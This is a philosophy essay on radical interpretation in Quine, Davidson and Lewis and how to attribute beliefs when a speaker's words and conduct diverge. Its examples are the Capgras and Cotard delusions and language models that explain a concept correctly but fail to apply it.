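# Radical interpretation and belief attribution when words and conduct diverge, in people and in AI systems

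## When what a speaker says and what it does come apart

Belief attribution means saying what someone believes, for example that a neighbour thinks it will rain or that a patient thinks the medicine is poison. In the second half of the twentieth century, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson worked out a method for doing this from scratch, using only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings. The method, called radical interpretation, relies on a speaker's words matching their actions, and sometimes they do not match. People with certain delusions assert things that their conduct seems to contradict, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can explain a rule correctly and then break it.

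### Two cases

A man with the Capgras delusion tells his doctor that the woman at home looks just like his wife but is an impostor. Yet he does not look for his missing wife, and he carries on eating and sleeping in the same house as the supposed impostor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes a husband like this, who shows no concern about where his wife has gone. It also mentions other patients who do worry about the missing person but are cooperative, even flirtatious, with the supposed impostor.

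The second case involves GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had it explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The explanation was clear and correct, but when they had the model write in that scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme. In response to a further question, it correctly classified the words as not rhyming.

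The same researchers found this repeatedly when they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to write an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. When asked only whether an example was genuine, it was wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. These results show that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models do this.

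### Belief, content and attitude

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. Researchers don't agree on a definition of belief, but *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) identifies two features that most of them accept. People form and revise beliefs on the basis of evidence, and beliefs lead people to act when they have the right desires. For example, someone who sees wet pavement comes to believe that it is raining and takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry. A person can imagine rain without any such evidence, and won't take an umbrella just because they imagined it.

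The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case. Two beliefs have the same content when they are true in the same circumstances, so an English speaker and a French speaker can share a belief about the weather even though they put it in different words. A person can also have different attitudes towards the same content. A husband might believe, hope or only imagine that his wife is in the next room. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Anyone who attributes a belief therefore makes a claim about the attitude and a claim about the content, and can be wrong about either.

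In everyday life people use both speech and action to find out what someone believes, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Speech is precise: the husband can say in one sentence that he thinks a substitution took place last Tuesday, which no amount of watching him would reveal. But speakers lie, joke and repeat phrases they have not thought about, and their sentences are evidence only for a listener who knows what the words mean. Action is harder to fake, since the agent usually has to give something up to do it. But any single action fits many beliefs, depending on what the agent wants. The man with the umbrella may expect rain, or he may be returning it to a friend.

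### The Capgras and Cotard delusions

The case report *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson’s Disease* recounts that Joseph Capgras first described the delusion in 1923. He and his colleague Reboul-Lachaux had a patient who held that doubles had replaced her husband, her children and her neighbours. Patients who are sane in every other respect, the kind philosophers tend to discuss, exist but are not typical. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, searched the records of a mental health service in North London and found 34 people with the delusion. For 30 of them, it concerned a partner or family member. Only nine had no other recorded delusion, and six months later, 23 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder.

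In Capgras patients, the bodily response behind the feeling that normally comes with seeing a familiar face is weak. A common explanation of the delusion is that a patient's wife therefore feels wrong to him, even though he can still judge that her face looks the same as ever. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some people seem to have the same brain damage but never conclude that anyone is an impostor. Many researchers therefore propose a second fault, in how the patient evaluates the idea that she is an impostor once it has occurred to him.

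Not every patient behaves like the husband in the first case. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes a man of 84 whose conduct matched his words. He demanded to see his wife's identity card, threatened to report her to the police, and broke down the door when she locked herself in the bathroom. In the London records, 14 of the 34 patients thought the impostor meant harm and six were verbally hostile, but none had a recorded act of physical violence. These counts don't show how common placid patients like the first husband are, because a patient can act on the conviction without violence, for instance by moving out.

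The Cotard delusion is the conviction that one is dead or does not exist. Sullivan-Bissett mentions two proposals about the experience behind it: the patient may lack an emotional response to all of her surroundings, as Capgras patients do to one person, or she may feel detached from herself. One patient, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, insisted in tears that she had died two weeks earlier, perhaps of the flu, and was anxious to find out whether the hospital was heaven. Her distress fits what she said. Her remarks that she had come into hospital with flu and that her boyfriend loved her fit less easily, because she offered them as ordinary facts about a continuing life. Some Cotard patients go much further and stop eating and washing because, they say, they are dead.

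### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. A program builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the function again. Training begins with an enormous body of mostly human writing. At each point in a text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. The developers then usually train the model further to act as an assistant, using example conversations and answers scored by people or automatic checks. Some models also work as agents, which means that software treats part of their output as commands and carries them out, for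 example by searching the web or editing a file.

This makes "conduct" a slightly odd word for a model. When the husband stays in the house, he is doing something other than talking. GPT-4o's account of the rhyme scheme and its failed verse are both text from the same process, and they differ in that the account states the rule while the verse has to follow it. An agent's commands look more like action in the ordinary sense, but they too begin as tokens.

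### Four readings of a divergence

To attribute a belief, an interpreter assigns the speaker an attitude and a content, and makes assumptions about what else influences the speaker's conduct. When words and conduct diverge, the interpreter can keep the ordinary belief and revise those assumptions, assign the words a different meaning, attribute an attitude other than belief, or conclude that the words had no determinate content.

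If this is a case of ordinary belief, the husband sincerely believes what he says and stays for some other reason. He may depend on whoever runs the house, or he may lack the drive to act on his conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a suggestion of this sort to Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome, who connect it with the loss of motivation in schizophrenia. Similarly, GPT-4o might have the rule right but fail to apply it, as a person who can explain a tennis serve may still hit the net. The comparison is a little strained, because anyone who can tell that two words do not rhyme should have little trouble finding a rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and hold that no human would give this combination of answers.

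Perhaps the words have changed their meaning. The husband might mean by "she is not my wife" that he no longer feels the warmth he used to feel on seeing her, and it would not be strange for a man who felt that way to stay at home. But then he should accept this paraphrase when his doctor offers it, and a patient who insists that a different woman is in the house does not. The model might use "rhyme" for some other relation between words, such as similar spelling, which the verse did satisfy. But GPT-4o used the word in the usual way when it judged its own verse, which counts against this explanation.

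Another possibility is that the speaker's words mean what they seem to mean but don't express a belief, as when someone lies, pretends or plays a role. The husband is probably not lying, since patients generally report their delusions sincerely. Gregory Currie has proposed that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. On this view, the husband only imagines that his wife is an impostor, which gives him no reason to leave her. A language model might produce its explanation of rhyme as an actor recites a surgeon's lines, without being able to do what the words describe. Its training rewards text of the kind a good teacher would write.

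On the last reading, the speaker's words have no definite content. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios called delusions "empty speech acts", utterances that have the form of a statement but state nothing. If Berrios is right, the husband's conduct does not conflict with his words, because they state nothing definite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Campbell, who treats delusions as disturbances in a person's fundamental beliefs, has explored the related problem of how hard deluded people can be for an interpreter to understand. On this reading, the model's explanation of ABAB would be a sequence of tokens that is likely after such a question, and no fact about the model would determine what it takes rhyme to be.

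How we interpret the husband's words affects what we should expect him to do if he regains his motivation and has somewhere to go. If he has an ordinary belief, he should leave. If he was only describing a lost feeling, or imagining, he should stay, and he should treat the woman as his wife when something serious depends on it, such as the signing of a will. If his words have no content, we can't use them to make predictions of this kind.

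### Evidence, truth and whether there is a fact

Disputes about such cases often confuse three questions that have separate answers. The first is what evidence would justify an interpreter in saying that the husband, or the model, believes something. Predictions like those about the will provide part of the answer. Mancoridis and colleagues give a more exact answer for the case of understanding a concept. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0), and write *f*\* for the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of test items such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those items agrees with it everywhere.

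Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will expose the mistake. A good definition is normally enough to show that a person understands the concept, but it is enough for a model only if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that humans also do. If a model agrees with *f*\*, the correct interpretation, on the whole keystone but departs from it elsewhere, it has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin story. The same answer can therefore be much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

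Philosophers also disagree about what makes an attribution true. Behaviour might be only evidence of belief, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The husband's belief would then be an inner state with characteristic causes and effects, and what he says and does would be among the effects. Interpretationists hold instead that to have a belief is just to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted by ascribing that belief. If belief is an inner state, examining the husband's brain or the model's parameters could in principle overturn an attribution that fits all the behaviour. For an interpretationist, it could do so only by changing which interpretation of the behaviour is best.

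There may also not always be a fact about what a speaker believes, which is different from our being unable to discover what the husband believes. A person standing on the threshold of a room is neither plainly in it nor plainly out of it, and a better view of the doorway will not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that delusions are in-between states of roughly this sort, because they only partly match the usual pattern of a belief. The rhyme case raises the same doubt about the model. The definition of potemkin understanding supposes that a model has a single interpretation *f*, which differs from the correct one. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, broke it, and then judged the result correctly, and it is not obvious that any single *f* explains all three answers.

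## How an interpreter gets from behaviour to beliefs

An interpreter needs a way to get from a speaker's behaviour to his beliefs before she can choose between interpretations of him. Quine, Davidson and another American philosopher, David Lewis, each described one. They wanted to know what settles the facts about meaning and belief, so they imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language or opinions, and asked what she could work out. Their procedures differ in how much they rely on the speaker's words and how much on his other behaviour, so they treat a divergence between words and conduct differently.

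### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist trying to translate a language wholly unknown to her, without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. Quine called this task radical translation.

A linguist interpreting an unfamiliar language will not get far by listening alone. Suppose the language has three sentences that translate as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one of them at a time, so the linguist never hears that the man who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". She has to put sentences to him as questions, in varied circumstances, and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

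The interpreter must recognise assent and dissent, and gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. Suppose the speaker usually answers her questions with "Evet" or "Yok". To work out which means yes, she can repeat his own remarks back to him and see which word he uses, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. She can also answer his remarks with each word in turn and see which he takes more calmly. Neither test is conclusive, so she can revise her guess if her later translations run into extraordinary trouble.

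She also needs to know that the rabbit prompted the assent. If someone is away tracking a giraffe, the man will assent all day to the sentence that reports it, whether or not rabbits run past. So Quine looked for changes of verdict. For sight, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short period. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence *S* if there is some other stimulation *s*′ such that the speaker would dissent from *S* after *s*′ and then assent to it after *s*. The negative stimulus meaning is the same with assent and dissent swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. Quine used patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

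"Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" if the two have roughly the same stimulus meaning. They won't match exactly, because speakers' answers also depend on what they know. A man who saw rabbits here an hour ago will assent to "Gavagai" when the grass twitches, but the linguist would not. Everyone in the village might also take a glimpse of a local fly as a sign of a rabbit, because the fly is usually found near rabbits. Quine argued that no experiment could separate the meaning of "Gavagai" from what the whole community knows about rabbits. The linguist's evidence about meaning therefore depends on speakers' beliefs from the start.

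Background knowledge affects assent to some sentences much more than others. People who look at the same thing in good light nearly always agree about "Red". Whether they assent to "Bachelor" when they see a man's face depends on what they know about him, so the stimulus meaning of "Bachelor" varies widely between people. Quine defined observation sentences as those whose stimulus meanings vary little between speakers, and the linguist starts with these.

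Even an observation sentence can mislead the interpreter. In one of Quine's examples, a man dissents from "Gavagai?" with the rabbit's ears in plain view, because he thinks she wants something to shoot and the rabbit is badly placed for a shot. She can make sense of his answer only by guessing what he thought she wanted. Quine counted such cases as interference, to be set aside if they are rare. But the Capgras husband presents a larger version of the same problem, because an answer that looks like a denial of the obvious may have a quite different explanation.

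The linguist can translate some logical words from assent and dissent alone. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns the man's assent into dissent and his dissent into assent. A connective means "and" if he assents to the compound exactly when he would assent to each part, and "or" if he dissents from the compound exactly when he would dissent from each part. The test sentences have to be short because people lose track of long ones. Under these tests, she could never find people who accept contradictions of the form "*p* and not *p*". If they seemed to, she would have mistranslated "and" or "not".

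The interpreter then divides the utterances into recurring pieces and pairs these with English words and constructions in a way that reproduces the translations she already has. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. They give her a translation manual, made up of a dictionary and a grammar, that covers endlessly many sentences she has never tested. Quine thought that rival sets of hypotheses could each fit all the speaker's behaviour. The manual only pairs sentences with sentences, but she can use it to report the speaker's opinions, since he presumably believes what his sincerely accepted sentences say.

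### Truth conditions, and one observation with two unknowns

Davidson wanted a theory that would let someone understand the speaker, and he thought a theory of truth could do this. For German, one line of such a theory would be:

"Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

The line mentions a German sentence and uses an English one to describe the weather. Anyone who understands the line knows what must be the case for the German sentence to be true. A dictionary entry that pairs "Es regnet" with "It is raining" is less informative, because someone who knew neither language could memorise it without learning that it concerned rain. Strictly, the line should also mention a time and place, since a German speaker who says "Es regnet" is talking about the weather around her at that moment.

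An interpreter can't learn the truth conditions of every sentence separately, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. The theory therefore has to derive them from a limited stock of axioms about words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with "Schnee ist weiss". One axiom is that "Schnee" refers to snow, another is that "ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if it is white, and a rule covers how the two combine. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The same axioms help with every other sentence about snow or white things.

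Davidson took this apparatus from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had used it to define truth for formal languages. Tarski required the sentence on the right of each line to translate the one on the left. A radical interpreter can't use that test, because she is still looking for translations, so Davidson required only that the lines be true. This seems far too weak, because it allows the line "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green." That line is true, since snow is white and grass is green, but it doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence.

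Davidson had two replies. First, the bad line would have to come from axioms, such as one on which "Schnee" stands for grass, and that axiom would produce false lines elsewhere, as when Germans point at a snowdrift and say "Das ist Schnee". Second, the lines have to hold as laws, so they must cover circumstances that have not arisen. If all the grass turned brown and the snow stayed white, "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true. These replies rule out the crude cases. They also show that the evidence for one line is partly the evidence for all the others that share its words.

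The interpreter observes that a speaker holds certain sentences true in certain circumstances. She can often tell this without knowing what the sentences mean, for instance because the speaker asserts them and seems honest. But a person holds a sentence true because of both what it means and what he believes, as Davidson (2004) points out in *Problems of Rationality*. Suppose a German says "Es regnet" in a downpour. The sentence may mean that it is raining, and he may believe that it is. But the observation would fit equally well if the sentence meant that the sun was shining and he wrongly believed that it was. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but she starts with neither.

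Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed and solve for meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about things like the weather in front of him, and that his beliefs are largely consistent. On that assumption, a sentence he holds true when it rains, and not otherwise, probably means that it is raining. Later the interpreter can use these meanings to catch his mistakes. If he says "Es regnet" when a sprinkler is wetting the window, she can keep her translation and say that he has a false belief.

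The interpreter relies on the principle of charity, which does not require her to agree with the speaker about everything. Whether she is entitled to rely on it is a separate question. Davidson held that agreement matters more on what anyone can see than on what people must infer, and more on general regularities than on particular cases. For example, someone may be wrong about which of two men is older without making us wonder what he means by "older".

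In this procedure, as in Quine's, almost all the evidence about what a speaker believes consists of sentences he accepts. Suppose an interpreter applied it to the husband who calls his wife an impostor. She would find that he understands "wife" and "impostor" in the usual way in other conversations, record that he sincerely holds the sentence true, and attribute the belief, giving little weight to the fact that he stays in the house.

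### Starting from preferences

Davidson came to think that this evidence was too narrow. In his 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", he pointed out that we can't tell whether someone accepts a sentence without assuming a good deal about their purposes, as with the man who thought the linguist wanted something to shoot. A theory of meaning therefore needs to cover desire too. Davidson wanted a theory that would let an interpreter work out a speaker's degrees of belief, strengths of desire and meanings together, without assuming any of them.

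His model was decision theory, the mathematical account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, then adds up the results. This total is the option's expected utility, and she chooses the option with the highest one. We can observe her choice but not the values or probabilities that led to it, so we again have two unknowns and one observation.

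The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way of separating beliefs from values in the 1920s. Suppose a woman who prefers tea to coffee can choose between two gambles. In the first, she gets tea if a coin lands heads and coffee if it lands tails. In the second, the drinks are swapped. If she doesn't care which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would want the tea on the likelier side. This establishes one probability, a half, without asking her for a number. An interpreter can then use the coin to measure her values. If she likes another drink exactly as much as the coin toss between tea and coffee, its value to her is halfway between theirs. Once the interpreter knows her values, her other choices reveal her other probabilities.

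But the person offering these gambles describes them in words, and assumes that the woman understands the words as he does. A radical interpreter can't assume that. Davidson proposed to start instead from a single attitude, a preference that one sentence rather than another be true, which the interpreter is supposed to detect before she knows what either sentence means. He adapted a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, which does without gambles. Write P(*s*) for how likely the agent thinks it is that *s* is true, and V(*s*) for how much she would welcome its being true. If *s* and *t* can't both be true, and she doesn't rule out both, then

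V(*s* or *t*) = [P(*s*) × V(*s*) + P(*t*) × V(*t*)] / [P(*s*) + P(*t*)].

This is an average, weighted by probability. If a letter brings either a prize or a bill, how welcome it is depends on how good the prize is, how bad the bill is, and how likely each one is. Now let *t* be the negation of *s*. The sentence "*s* or not-*s*" is true whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to welcome or regret it, and Jeffrey gives it the value 0. Solving for the probability gives

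P(*s*) = 1 / (1 − V(*s*) / V(not-*s*)).

Suppose that the truth of *s* would be worth 30 to the agent and its falsity −10. Then she gives *s* a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. By the same reasoning, someone who would be delighted to win a prize but only slightly disappointed to miss it probably never expected to win.

To use the formula, the interpreter must be able to recognise "not". Davidson's method relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be good news. If the agent prefers *s* to a sentence that is true whatever happens, she can't also prefer not-*s* to it. Davidson stated this rule using only the connective "not both", from which logicians can define all the others ("not-*s*", for example, is "not both *s* and *s*"). He showed that if an unknown connective obeys the rule for all sentences, and the agent isn't indifferent throughout, the connective must mean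 "not both". So the interpreter can identify a logical word from a pattern in her preferences before understanding any complete sentence.

The interpreter can then compare the probabilities the agent assigns to sentences. If the agent would welcome the truth of two sentences equally but would mind the falsity of one of them less, the agent thinks that one less likely. With enough such comparisons, the interpreter can construct a scale of probabilities and derive the desirabilities from it. She looks at the agent's surroundings only after this step. If the agent gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter takes the sentence to be true just when the coffee is ready. For sentences further from observation, she looks at which other sentences the agent counts as evidence for them.

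Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle work out all three unknowns from one kind of evidence. He did not suggest that anyone learns a language this way. Even in principle, the method requires the agent's preferences to fit the axioms. The interpreter must also recognise, from what the agent does, a preference for one sentence's truth over another's, which Davidson acknowledged is already a mental state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson challenge a broader argument that they associate with Lewis and Davidson. According to that argument, an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could deduce anyone's beliefs and desires, because preferences that meet certain conditions fix an agent's probabilities and utilities. The mathematics supports the step from such preferences to probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't show that a real person's preferences meet the conditions,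 or how to infer a preference from the movements of a body.

Under the theory, the interpreter infers an agent's confidence in "the bridge is safe" from a pattern of preferences, and the agent's saying the sentence aloud no longer settles how confident she is.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, stated the problem in its most general form. He imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would behave in other circumstances. From this we must work out what Karl believes and desires, as expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts determine the facts about belief, desire and meaning. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called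 his statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since Karl is not a unique being.

An acceptable interpretation has to satisfy six constraints, which Lewis took from common sense about people. Among them, Charity requires that Karl, the person being interpreted, believe and want roughly what we would if we had had his evidence and training. Truthfulness requires that he take part in a convention of saying things only when they are true. Generativity requires that finitely many rules cover all his sentences. The Triangle Principle requires that his beliefs be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

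The other two constraints link belief to what Karl does and to what he says. Rationalization requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory. What Karl does at a given moment should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then. "Behaviour" here means bare bodily movement, such as the path of his fingers rather than the signing of a cheque, because calling it signing already interprets it. Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in his speech. He should normally believe, to a high degree, the sentences that we could get him to utter, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.

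When words and conduct match, both constraints lead to the same belief. When they diverge, Manifestation favours the belief that fits what Karl says, while Rationalization favours the one that fits what he does. The exception for deception covers liars, but it does not cover a man who sincerely says that his wife is an impostor and continues to live with her.

Lewis compared different orders in which to apply the constraints. In one method, which he built from Davidson's early work, the interpreter first reads Karl's beliefs off his speech and later turns to the rest of his behaviour, mainly to find out what he wants. Lewis thought this relied too much on language. He preferred to start with all of Karl's behaviour, treating speech as just one part of it. Rationalization and Charity together fix Karl's beliefs and desires, and the interpreter then works out what his sentences mean. In this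 method, Manifestation follows from the other constraints, so it is no longer a separate requirement.

I don't think this order simply removes the conflict for a sincere speaker, even though Manifestation drops out. Speaking is behaviour too, and Lewis's own constraints require Karl to have a reason for it.

Suppose someone says that a bridge is safe and then walks round it. The interpreter has to find one set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of both the remark and the walk. There is such a set if, for example, he believes the bridge is unsafe and said otherwise to calm a frightened child. If there is none, one of the two actions lacks a good reason. The conflict between his words and conduct then remains, because the interpreter can't fully satisfy Rationalization, the principle that a person's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

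Lewis allowed that people satisfy the constraints only for the most part. Where they fall short, as in his example of a compulsive thief's confused desires, several interpretations may balance the constraints differently, with nothing to make one of them correct.

### The bridge

Before an interpreter settles for a compromise, she should check that the conflict is real. Suppose that a hiker says "the bridge is safe" but takes a detour. The detour costs her 30, in whatever units measure what she cares about, and a fall from the bridge would cost her 1,000. Let *p* be her degree of belief that the bridge will hold. If she crosses, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 1,000, so crossing is rational only if

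(1 − *p*) × 1,000 < 30,

which means that *p* must be above 0.97. If she were 99% confident, her expected loss from crossing would be only 10, and she ought to cross. Her detour therefore suggests that she is less confident than that. At *p* = 0.95, for example, the expected loss is 50 and the detour makes sense.

But the interpreter has assumed that she knows how bad a fall would be for the hiker. If a fall would be a loss of 10,000, then even at *p* = 0.99 the hiker's expected loss from crossing is 100, and she is right to walk round. The same detour fits both a doubtful hiker and a confident one who has more to lose. If the loss would be more than 300,000, the detour fits even a confidence of 0.9999, and most people would call a bridge safe on those odds. In that case the hiker's words and conduct only appear to diverge. She means what she says and believes it, but doesn't think the time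 saved is worth even a tiny risk of death.

More choices would narrow the possibilities. Suppose the interpreter makes the detour longer and finds the hiker switches to the bridge when the detour costs more than 50. Then (1 − *p*) multiplied by the cost of a fall is 50. That fits a confidence of 0.95 with a cost of 1,000, and also a confidence of 0.99 with a cost of 5,000. To tell which pair is right, the interpreter can use Ramsey's idea and find out what the hiker would give up to avoid an even chance of the same fall. If the answer is 500, a fall costs her 1,000 and her confidence is 0.95. If it is 2,500, a fall costs her 5,000 and her confidence is 0.99. This assumes she has no other reason for her choice, such as a better view from the longer path.

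Suppose the answer is 500, and the hiker still insists, with no reason to deceive anyone, that she is completely certain the bridge will hold. Now her words and choices really conflict, because her words imply a *p* close to 1 and her choices imply 0.95. The interpreter can't reconcile them by changing how bad she considers a fall, because her other choices have already fixed that value. The interpreter could decide that the hiker exaggerates, or that by "safe" she means only that the bridge has passed its inspection. The interpreter could also give up the assumption that the detour was rational, if the hiker turns out to be terrified of heights.

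The same check helps with the husband who thinks his wife is an impostor. Leaving home may be very hard for him, so staying is weak evidence that he doubts what he says. His failure to look for his wife is stronger evidence, because calling the police takes almost no effort. Suppose he is 90% sure that his wife is missing. Not calling is then rational only if he expects the benefit of a call, should she be missing, to be less than about 1.1 times the burden of making it. He might expect so little because he hardly cares whether she comes back, or because he is sure the police would do nothing. An interpreter can look for signs of either, for instance by asking whether he misses her or by offering to make the call for him.

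## Why an interpreter must assume rationality, and how much

Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely right about his surroundings and largely consistent. Lewis's interpreter assumes that Karl has good reasons for what he does. Neither interpreter can discover this by observation, because each needs the assumption to make sense of what they observe. Davidson and Lewis both thought the assumption was more than a useful rule of thumb, because any believer has to be rational to some degree. If they are right, the Capgras husband's words might be so much at odds with the evidence and with his own conduct that they don't express a belief, however sincere he is.

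### Truth, sense or knowledge

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, while discussing how we find out whom a speaker means by a name. He imagined a man called Charles who makes five assertions about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and was married to Boadicea. Wilson proposed that we take the name to refer to the person of whom the most assertions are true. Four are true of Julius Caesar, and only one is true of Prasutagus, Boadicea's actual husband. So Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about his marriage.

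Davidson applied the idea to whole languages. Under his principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his position, and under his principle of coherence, she assumes that he reasons logically. Davidson sometimes described this as maximising agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that misleading. The interpreter wants the most coherent account of the speaker's beliefs, and sometimes that account includes false beliefs. For example, if his teachers told him that swallows spend the winter at the bottom of ponds, she should expect him to believe it.

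Richard Grandy made this point into a separate principle, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). An interpreter who follows it assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as her own are, and asks what she would think in his circumstances. Suppose a traveller in the desert sees a mirage and says "There's water over there", and by chance there is a hidden spring in that direction. An interpreter who only wanted to make his words true could take him to be talking about the spring. Under the principle of humanity, she takes him to have made the mistake anyone would make on seeing a mirage.

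Timothy Williamson has argued that an interpreter should maximise a speaker's knowledge, not just his true beliefs. Suppose a man looks at a woman across a room and guesses from her face that she is a dentist, comes from Leeds and has three brothers. All three guesses are wrong, but they happen to be true of a woman in Toronto. An interpreter who maximised true beliefs would conclude that he means the woman in Toronto. But he knows nothing about her, and he knows that the woman across the room is wearing a green coat, so an interpreter who maximises knowledge will conclude that he means the woman he can see.

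These versions lead to different interpretations of the Capgras husband. An interpreter who tries to read his statements as true will look for an unusual meaning of "she is not my wife", such as that his old warmth towards her has gone. Quine recommended something similar when he wrote that startlingly false assertions probably result from hidden differences of language. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity will instead ask what they themselves might think if a familiar face suddenly felt strange. This interpreter can accept that the husband means what he says and is mistaken, but still has to explain why he is so sure.

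### Why charity is not a courtesy

Davidson thought "charity" a poor name for the assumption that a speaker is mostly right, because it suggests that the interpreter is doing the speaker a favour. She needs the assumption to understand him at all. If she assumed that a German speaker was usually wrong, the rain would be no clue to what "Es regnet" means, because he could be wrong about the weather in endlessly many ways, such as taking the rain for sunshine or snow.

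Davidson also argued that people can disagree only if they agree about a great deal. Suppose a man says his kettle is haunted. We can take this as a strange belief about a kettle as long as he accepts that it holds water, sits on the stove and whistles when it boils. If he rejected all of that too, we would have no reason to think he was talking about a kettle. Logical consistency matters for the same reason. If he sincerely accepted both that the kettle was empty and that it was full, and saw no problem, we couldn't say what he expected to happen when he tipped it over.

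This argument shows what an interpreter needs. Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that nobody has beliefs without being largely rational. To reach it, he needed another premise, that an interpreter who knew enough about a person's behaviour and surroundings could find out everything that person believed. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds that Davidson gives very little support for this premise, and that this support already assumes minds are open to interpretation. Ellis doesn't claim that the premise is false, but someone who regards beliefs as inner states has no reason to accept it. A person might have beliefs too muddled for anyone else to work out, just as a message in a code that nobody can break still has a meaning.

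McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that the principle of charity has an absurd consequence. If the nature of belief guarantees that most of what people believe is true, a sceptic who wonders whether all our beliefs about the external world are false isn't raising a real possibility. McGinn thinks the sceptic's worry plainly makes sense, so he concludes that interpretation doesn't require charity.

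Davidson accepted the consequence that McGinn finds absurd. Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* attributes to him the view that general sceptical claims are unintelligible. He held that our most basic beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. On this view, if a machine had fed someone all his experiences, his beliefs would seem to be about the machine's states, and most of them would be true. So McGinn's objection will persuade only people who are more confident that the sceptic's question makes sense than in Davidson's theory of content. Many people are, but the objection doesn't give Davidson a reason to change his mind.

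McGinn proposes that the interpreter should first work out how things look and feel to the speaker, and only then attribute beliefs and meanings. This works well for the Capgras husband, because the interpreter can start from the fact that his wife's face no longer feels familiar to him, without assuming that he is right about who the woman is. But the interpreter still has to infer a belief from that experience, and it is hard to see how to do so without assuming that he responds to his experiences fairly sensibly. McGinn's method therefore seems to drop the principle of correspondence but keep some of the principle of coherence.

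### Irrationality in a divided mind

People are often irrational, and Davidson had to explain how this is possible if charity is a condition of having a mind. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (Davidson, 2004) describes irrationality as a failure within reason. A stone can't be irrational because it has no reasons. This leaves the interpreter with a dilemma. If she explains a man's irrational act too well, she shows that it was reasonable. But if she attributes too much incoherence to him, she loses the coherent background against which one act could count as irrational.

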